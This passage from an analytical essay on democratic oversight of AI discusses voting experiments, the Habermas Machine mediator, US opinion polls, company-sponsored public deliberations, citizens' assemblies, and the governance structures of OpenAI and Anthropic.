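In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the same platform. The experiment compared quadratic voting with ranked voting, again with equal and 20/80 splits of tokens. The 183 participants included people with visual impairments and people from Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. They discussed pictures an AI model had generated for the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", and voted on how the model should handle stereotypes.

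In the report's breakdown of votes from 102 participants, the option to track and apply users' preferences came first in all four groups, with 30% to 34% of the tokens. Using additional information about the user came second under ranked voting, while letting users add tags to their requests came second under quadratic voting. Quadratic voters gave the additional-information option a share 11 percentage points lower than ranked voters did. The overall effect of the voting method was statistically significant in a simple analysis, but not in one that allowed that effect to depend on how the tokens were split.

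Participants rated quadratic voting 0.39 points fairer than ranked voting, but rated it lower on participation and civil liberties. They also leaned towards seeing it as worse for liberal democracy, whereas the later study found that it strengthened people's sense of liberal democracy. The two experiments used different participants, topics and comparison rules, so we can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results. They therefore don't give a council good grounds for choosing quadratic voting because people find it more democratic.

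### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that tries to write a statement a divided group can endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built it, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, reported how it performed. It works in six steps:

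1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule that near-identical drafts can't distort, and shows the group the drafts that did best.
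5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, again in private.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft and rank new statements. The participants vote again, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

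The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited most of them through an online work platform and selected only 200 to match the population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of such tools, nevertheless calls all 5,734 a representative sample.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups from 439 people and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine also wrote its statements in seconds, while people took minutes. The human mediators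 were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a further experiment with 245 people, groups ranked statements higher when the machine had received their criticisms than when it hadn't, so the preference wasn't only due to the extra work participants had put in.

### Changes in agreement

The researchers also measured whether people's own opinions moved closer together. They scored each group by the difference between the percentages of its members on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous group scored 100. Among 1,692 participants in three rounds of data collection, the average score rose by about eight points. In the first round, the share of unanimous groups grew from 23% to 39%.

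The average gain of eight points is modest. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the gain equals about one such switch for every five groups. Participants reported no change in their views after 60% of the discussions.

When 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement stayed the same. But opinions seemed to converge when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, as they did with an AI mediator, so the benefit may come from having a good mediator rather than from using AI.

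The machine's statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of the members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's views still moved towards the majority more often, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority on a council could therefore get concessions in the text and still lose members to the majority.

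Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share all of it. Approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a council could reach a decision. All nine members of a council could endorse a statement that a model needs careful testing and that delay has drawbacks, yet remain as split as before over releasing the model. In the experiments, no decision took effect and nobody lost anything by failing to agree. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if members base their opinions on a developer's misleading test results, the statement may repeat the mistake.

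### Larger groups and rival systems

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider how the team's system might serve many more people. They acknowledge that the experiments covered groups of no more than five, and that aiming for approval in a large group could produce short, bland statements. A human would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions was accurate.

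One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. An AI system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Participants could inspect the statement at each level, which would make errors easier to find. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it could let a minority take control, as can happen when separate groups elect a council. If every level followed its majority, 216 well-placed people out of 1,000 could control the result, though seating people at random would make that unlikely.

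The model that predicts people's rankings could also be a target for capture, because its predictions are used as the simulated votes. It may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or whose opinions were rare in its training data. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. This safeguard would matter even more if a frontier developer supplied the mediator for a council deciding about the developer's own model. A newer model isn't necessarily a better predictor. The original system used Chinchilla, a small and now old language model, which performed better at this task with special training than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did without it.

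*Habermolt* (2026) proposes a different design, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that the Habermas Machine saves work for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives would do that work for them. But a person who doesn't follow the discussion can't easily tell whether her representative has conceded too much, and she has no chance to change her own mind by listening.

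Other systems show the range of opinion instead of producing a single statement. On the online platform Pol.is, people vote on each other's comments, and the software groups those who vote alike, which shows where the groups disagree. Sara Fish and her colleagues have developed a way to choose a set of statements that represents a population's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A council could use either approach to identify its blocs before a vote, but it would still need a voting rule.

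An AI assistant can also improve a conversation without bringing opinions closer. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive online political conversations. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Their positions on policy didn't change. If the same happened on a council, its members would treat each other better but could still be deadlocked.

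### Objections to aiming for consensus

Some critics think agreement is the wrong target for a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and that a system designed to maximise it may hinder people from reasoning for themselves. Palomo Hernández objects that the choices of goal, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. In the Habermas Machine's experiments, participants never spoke to each other, which protects shy members from pressure but gives nobody a chance to build trust.

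A group statement can record several opinions, and the revised statements gave minorities extra weight, which partly answers Volpe's objection. The objection is still serious for oversight decisions. If one member of a council believes that a release would be catastrophic and the other eight don't, a statement that all nine can accept will probably tone down her warning. An ordinary vote with a published dissent would preserve her full warning for whoever decides next.

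## What surveys, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI have found

A published dissent matters only if the next decision-maker takes it seriously, and people disagree about who that decision-maker should be. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans about this choice since 2025. The wording of the questions matters as much as the percentages because it changes the answers.

### Whom Americans trust to decide

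Morning Consult polled 1,501 US adults online from 27 to 30 May 2026. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, a larger share than trusted the general public, state governments or Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all.

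The nonprofit Fathom found the same preference for experts but much more trust in companies, in 2025 (Fathom 2025) and early 2026 (Fathom, *AI Governance*).

| Group | Fathom, 2025 | Fathom, early 2026 | Washington AI Network, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts or scientists | 56% | 71% | 54% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 61% | – |
| Federal government or agencies | 35% | 51% | – |
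| Elected officials or Congress | – | 37% | 36% |
| State governments | – | – | 41% |
| General public | – | – | 47% |

The 2025 figure is for trust in "the federal government" and the 2026 figure is for trust in "federal agencies", so the 16-point increase does not necessarily mean that trust in Washington rose. People may also think better of a technology company than of the executive who runs it. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), Fathom's 2,036 respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, which may have affected their later answers. Fathom also has a cause of its own, and its announcement, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, linked the results to state bills on independent verification of AI products.

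The order of the questions can also affect the answers. In January 2026 a poll for the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) asked 1,800 people how much they trusted the Trump administration "to regulate AI in a way that protects the public". Of these, 36% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and 55% "not a lot" or "not at all". In the published results this question follows two others, about whether the administration is too close to Big Tech and who benefits most from the president's AI policies. People who had just answered those questions would probably have had favouritism in mind.

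When Morning Consult asked whose judgment on AI regulation people trusted more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% weren't sure. Among daily users of AI, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. A council that gave most of its public seats to users could therefore be friendlier to developers than the public is.

Americans doubt their government but still want it to have power over AI. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two thirds of the 2,064 adults in a May 2026 YouGov poll thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. Yet 80% of 1,690 adults supported federal authority to block a risky system, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In the same poll, 43% said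 rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they would mainly protect the public. When 1,330 adults had to choose whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

The ranking changes again when people are asked who can be trusted to *use* AI responsibly. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the federal government scores −28 (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) and AI companies score −14. This result doesn't support leaving release decisions to the companies, because using AI responsibly is a different task from deciding whether an AI system should be released.

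The preference for scientists is also ambiguous. Someone who trusts scientists to "make decisions about AI" may want them to test a model, which is a factual matter where expertise helps most, or to decide how much danger is acceptable. In a more specific 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests and evaluations, according to a summary by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

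### How fast, and on what terms

In polls, most Americans say they want AI development to slow down. In October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast.

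Fewer people want a complete stop. In a Quinnipiac University poll from about the same time, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, 47% wanted to slow it down, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The four options run from slowest to fastest, and the median respondent wants a slowdown. If people's rankings are single-peaked, meaning they like options less the further they are from their first choice in either direction, slowing down beats a pause by 66% to 30% and the current pace by 77% to 19%.

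In the poll Austin cites, 63% favoured a pause while safeguards are put in place. The two polls used different questions, and Austin's also covered data centre construction, but the gap shows how much a pollster can influence the answer by leaving out the middle option. The chair of the nine-member council could influence the result in the same way.

Support also depends on what people must give up and what they are offered. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. Any international council that could outvote the United States would need that concession. In the Washington AI Network's poll, people opposed a local data centre by 47% to 34%, but supported it by 50% to 24% when the offer included cheaper electricity, subsidised internet, 500 local jobs, school funding and environmental guarantees. No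 single benefit was enough. This fits the theory that compensation can settle a conflict of interest, although people were judging promises on a questionnaire and might trust a real developer less.

Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only a broad indication of how people may judge a proposal. These polls are also all American, so a council that relied on them would hear only from a country with about 4% of the world's population.

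### What AI companies have asked the public

Most people who answer a survey have spent little time thinking about the topic. Deliberative polls try to correct this with briefings, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts.

Working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Meta has sponsored the largest exercises of this kind in the technology industry. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in Meta's virtual reality products, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants considered how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural differences and how long to keep data. Meta reported that majorities in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States at the 2023 forum accepted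 chatbots that use past conversations, if users know about it.

Meta was free to ignore these results. Landemore, who would like the forums to become a permanent institution, describes them as "one-off pilots measuring sentiment". Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the project has since grown into a consortium of several companies. Rose worked on the forums at Meta, so he may be biased in their favor.

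The choice of topic limited the forums more than their lack of binding force did. A discussion of how a chatbot should use people's data starts from the premise that the company will release the chatbot. Organisers can guard against slanted evidence by asking a panel of people with opposing views to vet the briefing, but this doesn't help a participant who thinks the sponsor has asked the wrong question.

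OpenAI has consulted the public in two ways. Its 2023 programme, which paid for the work on Inclusive.AI, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 the company's collective alignment study asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank different chatbot answers to the same request. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted proposed changes and decided which to make, adopting some and declining or postponing others.

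In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans write a constitution for a model, the list of principles that developers use to train it. A survey company recruited the participants to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements. The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into principles, trained one model on them, and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

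The two constitutions overlapped by about half. Landemore reports that the model trained on the public version gave less biased answers in some areas, and she takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison of two models, and a different sample of people might have written a different document. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the exercise and added it to Claude's constitution. Landemore says a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

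In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. A sample that large can reveal rare opinions. But the participants were all customers, and they answered separately, so nobody had to defend a view or hear from someone the technology had harmed.

### How the consensus score works

Anthropic's exercise ran on Pol.is, the platform that groups people who vote alike. To find statements that both sides of a divided public accept, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. For each statement, the software calculates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. With *k* groups, the score is

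*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where *p*₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, and so on. If 90% of one group and 30% of another agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If 60% of each agree, it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although the average is 60% in both cases. For two groups whose shares are *m* + *d* and *m* − *d*, the score is *m*² − *d*², so a wider gap always lowers it. The software also adds one imaginary vote for and one against in each group, which stops a statement from getting a perfect score after two or three votes.

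Every group counts equally, whatever its size. Suppose one group has 950 people and the other has 50. If 90% of the large group and 30% of the small group accept a statement, 870 of the 1,000 people support it. It still scores lower than a statement that 60% of each group accept, which only 600 people support. Counting groups equally protects minorities and nearly gives each group a veto, since a statement that one group unanimously rejects scores about zero.

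The protection depends on how the software draws the groups. Fifty people who agreed beforehand to vote the same way might be classed as a separate group and gain that near-veto. Scores from exercises with different numbers of groups aren't comparable, because 60% agreement in each group gives 0.36 with two groups and 0.22 with three.

Suppose an oversight council has two groups, and release is acceptable to 90% of the first and 10% of the second, while hold is acceptable to 10% of the first and 90% of the second. Both options score 0.09. If half of each group accepts limited release, that option scores 0.25 and wins. But if nobody proposes a compromise, the score leaves the council with a tie between release and hold.

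Anthropic could leave divisive statements out of the public constitution, and it omitted several about whether a model should put individual liberty or collective welfare first. A council that has to decide about a finished model can't avoid divisive questions this way, because if it doesn't decide, the default outcome takes effect.

### Assemblies that governments have convened

A citizens' assembly meets for longer than a deliberative poll and produces recommendations of its own. Organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. DemocracyNext supports them but concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

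Citizens' assemblies and similar forums have recently begun to discuss AI. Rose lists a civic assembly in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* reports that Taiwan has held citizen forums on AI governance on Stanford's online platform. In the European Union, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months to discuss threats to democracy. AI was one topic among many. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would inform its work. The Commission did not commit to adopting any of them.

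An assembly of 150 randomly selected people can include many kinds of people, but it is less reliable for settling a close vote. If the public favoured a proposal by 55% to 45%, a majority of the assembly would oppose it about one time in ten. Many people also decline the invitation. Organisers can correct for differences in age and education, but correcting for differences in political interest is harder.

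Rose argues that regular public input rebuilds trust in government, and cites figures from Audrey Tang, the digital minister who introduced many of Taiwan's new methods. By Tang's figures, trust in Taiwan rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. The consultations probably account for only part of that increase, because Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic unusually well.

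France's Citizens' Convention for Climate has a more complete record than any assembly on AI. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 members chosen by lottery worked out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulations. The members approved 149 proposals, and Macron accepted all but three.

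| The convention's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a low-carbon alternative takes less than four hours | The climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours |
| Make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime | The law created a lesser offence |
| Add the protection of the environment to the first article of the constitution | The two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the wording, and the government gave up |
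| Tax large dividends at 4% to pay for the transition | Macron rejected it immediately |
| Lower the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h | Macron rejected it immediately |

In February 2021 the assembly's members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled their proposals. The assembly had reached decisions without much trouble, and the deadlock over the constitution came afterwards, between two chambers that each had a veto. Ministers and parliament weakened other proposals at a stage when industries could lobby as usual. Choosing members by lottery makes an assembly hard for interest groups to capture, but a group that expects to lose there can wait and lobby at the next stage.

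Parliament had a respectable reason to amend the proposals, because voters can remove its members but not the 150 participants, whose role had ended. In Ireland, by contrast, the final decision went to voters. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion in 2017, parliament called a referendum, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly's advice became law through a vote open to the whole electorate, which gave it a stronger claim to legitimacy than choosing the assembly's members by lottery could.

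*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers give too much attention to lotteries and deliberation, and recommends studying the lasting groups through which people act together. The French case gives this some support, because the convention had no party, members or funds with which to punish a government that broke its promise. A trade union that had won the same concessions could have called a strike.

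### How much power the public received

Aviv Ovadya and his colleagues devised the Democracy Levels framework to grade how much of a decision an authority, such as a developer or a government, hands over to a democratic process. At the lowest level, the authority decides alone. At successively higher levels, the process informs the authority's decision, specifies a decision that the authority can still refuse, or makes a decision that binds the authority. At the highest level, the process can also initiate decisions and change its own rules.

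Here is roughly where the exercises fall on that scale.

| Exercise | What participants produced | Who could refuse it | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums | Opinions before and after discussion | Meta | Informs |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Rankings of chatbot answers | OpenAI | Informs |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Principles for an experimental model | Anthropic | Specifies, for the experiment only |
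| European citizens' panel | 23 recommendations | European Commission | Informs |
| French climate convention | 149 proposals | President and parliament | Specifies |

None of these surveys, polls and assemblies bound the authority to follow its results. Those sponsored by AI companies concerned how a model should behave, not whether to train, release or pause it. Together, the exercises show that large and varied groups can discuss AI and reach usable conclusions, which answers the objection that the subject is too technical for ordinary people. But they leave open what a group would decide if a release worth billions depended on it, and how hard a developer would then try to influence the members.

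A higher step on this scale is not always better. A company could reach one by handing a binding decision to a badly chosen group, which would give power to whoever chose the group.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang argue in a September 2026 proposal that a shared slowdown needs both evaluators inside the companies and a witness whom all the rivals believe. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of developers and governments, as that witness.

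An assembly chosen by worldwide lottery would be very hard for one country to pack. If organisers drew 1,000 people in proportion to population, only about 42 would be Americans. That small share would appeal to other countries, but it is also the main political obstacle, because American support for cooperation falls when it means ceding control. The assembly would also depend on the evaluators for its facts, so a government that distrusted them would have little reason to trust the assembly's report.

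Time is the other difficulty. France needed 22 months to get from the convention's first session to the climate law, and Anthropic's experimental wait before it uses a new model internally is 14 days. With Andrew Sorota, Landemore and Tang had already proposed a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In August 2026 Landemore conceded that there may no longer be time to begin with one, and suggested three stages:

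1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people worldwide what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft global constitution within months.
2. People discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A final global assembly, which the United Nations might convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

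The first stage would be fast because the companies already reach so many people. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion monthly users in June 2026. But this stage would put the companies with the most to gain in charge of asking the questions and summarising the answers. Landemore recognises the danger and cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She suggests having several companies' models debate the draft, to record their disagreements, and publishing the results by region so that an average doesn't hide real differences.

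Users are also an unrepresentative group. A third of Americans have never used an AI chatbot, according to the Washington AI Network, and the heaviest users answered most of its questions 20 to 40 points differently from the country as a whole. Landemore replies that many constitutions we now accept began with worse exclusions, such as excluding women, and that later generations corrected them. This is a reasonable defence of a provisional text, but it is weaker if developers use the draft to justify a release before the later stages happen, because a later assembly can't recall a model whose weights are public.

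The finished constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. She hopes that countries and companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint research and favourable deals on chips. But the governments with the most power over AI are those that control the chip supply, and a threat to withhold chips would put the least pressure on them.

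### A council that chooses model constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes an American body with a narrower task and more power. A lottery would select 100 people to serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three model constitutions from submissions by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train the models it offered on one of the three. Other companies could ignore the council, but Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative contracts and thinks private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

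On the Democracy Levels scale, the council would bind the government as a buyer but leave developers free to refuse. That is more than any company has offered, and it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The council would still have no say over whether a developer trains or releases a model.

The voting rule for the 100 members would matter a great deal. Under bloc voting, where each member votes for three constitutions, any 51 who agree would choose all three. If each member votes for only one, any 26 who agree are sure of getting their favourite. A single vote is fairer to minorities, but it would also help developers, who need only one lenient text on the list because they may adopt whichever of the three they like. If a fifth of the public would support such a text, a random sample of 100 would include at least 26 supporters about 9% of the time.

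Under Frazier's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would check submissions for undue risks, which would remove the worst submissions. If a new capability made a constitution inadequate, the agency could also recall the council to consider amendments, so members wouldn't have to wait two years. The briefing is a weaker point because experts from government and industry would write it, and members who knew little about AI beforehand would have few ways to notice what it left out. Briefings from critics of the industry and a budget for members to call their own witnesses would help.

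### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to include community assemblies and global deliberation in the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper in Geneva and recommendations for the next round of the dialogue. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies, so it is still at an early stage.

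The Global Citizens' Assembly began as a permanent body in New York in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and other countries. Patel and Wilson (2025), who both help run the assembly, write in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that it took up climate change first and planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. One of their priorities is "institutional docking", which means attaching an assembly to an official body that will receive its conclusions.

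Experience elsewhere suggests this is the right priority. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes studies of online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. They warn that such platforms can attract many people but give them little real influence unless an institution commits to responding. A useful minimum would be a deadline for the receiving body to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why it won't, though it could still reject them all.

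### What an assembly should decide

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often lump together. The first is to state what a society values and how much risk it will accept in return. An assembly is well suited to this because it takes careful discussion rather than technical skill and is rarely urgent. The second task, diagnosing a technical incident, is a poor fit for an assembly because it requires speed, specialist knowledge and information that might be dangerous to share.

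The third task, choosing an emergency response, needs both speed and democratic consent. Xiyue proposes that the assembly set the limits in advance and that officials act within them. The fourth task, reviewing afterwards whether officials and companies kept to those limits, again suits an assembly.

Rose divides the work similarly: the public sets values and priorities, and experts carry them out. This answers most of the objections about expertise and speed, but it leaves open who decides what counts as a technical question. For example, whether safeguards are good enough is only partly a technical question. Experts can estimate that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, but whether that is good enough depends on how much harm people will accept. If a developer can label the whole question as technical, the assembly never considers it. The assembly could guard against this by stating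 its limits as numbers or specific events and leaving experts only to check whether a model has crossed them.

To judge in a review whether an emergency pause was justified, members may need the same sensitive test results that made it unwise to involve them at the time. Xiyue raises this problem only for diagnosis, but it applies to reviews too. A few members could get security clearance and report to the rest, although a small group is easier to mislead or win over than a large one.

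Suppose an assembly decided in advance that an official may pause a training run for up to 14 days if two independent evaluators report that a model has attacked an outside system. The official could act within an hour, and the developer would know the rule before training began. Six months later, a second assembly with new members could review whether the reports were sound and whether the official had restarted the run too soon.

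## How boards and trusts at AI companies have decided

No assembly has powers like these yet. Anyone who can stop a frontier training run within an hour works for the developer. The companies also set up the boards, trusts and committees that supervise those people. The table compares the decision rules of four such bodies. Meta's Oversight Board rules on social media posts, not AI models, but it has the longest record.

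| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's foundation | A release | Executives decide |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Nothing directly, but it elects most directors | The board and executives decide |
| Evaluators working inside the companies | The developer | Nothing | Executives decide |
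| Meta's Oversight Board | Its own members and trustees (Meta helped choose the first) | Meta's decision on a single post | Meta's decision stands |

In all four cases, management gets its way if the body does nothing, so a vacant seat or a missing document helps the people the body is supposed to check.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit with a board of six controlled OpenAI. Investors had no vote on the board, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November four of the six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, which was formally enough to decide the matter. They said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

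Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of the board removing him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Investors also pressed for his return, and the dispute endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board.

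The staff, the investors and Microsoft had power because they could leave, although they would have scored zero on a voting power index. The directors had little to bargain with, because if the talks had failed, they would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it.

Whether this was capture is debatable. The employees were nearly unanimous, and a law firm's review later found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe. But many of the people who signed the letter had money at stake, while the nonprofit's duty was to humanity as a whole, which had no part in the talks. The episode shows who could put pressure on a board that stopped a dangerous model, though not what would happen to that board.

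### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September, Altman gave up his seat and the committee became an independent body that could delay launches, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

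In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The foundation controls the company through special voting rights to appoint and replace all its directors.

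OpenAI's safety committee stayed with the company's foundation. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can demand more safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

The veto has weaknesses. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. Delaware's terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who weren't on the company's board. Two directors can raise objections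 but can't outvote the others. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so a long halt could shrink its endowment.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets outsiders choose directors but doesn't give them a veto over releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats and is designed to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In October 2026 there were four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Because trustees elect their successors, they are hard for Anthropic to replace, but the groups most affected by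 its models have no say in who serves.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It also has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace their directors, and those directors would then have to overrule management, which could take longer than the release itself.

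Anthropic's trust didn't have a majority on the company's board during the safety incidents of summer 2026. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of its directors resigned in May and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors from the trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have won any vote that split the board between those two groups.

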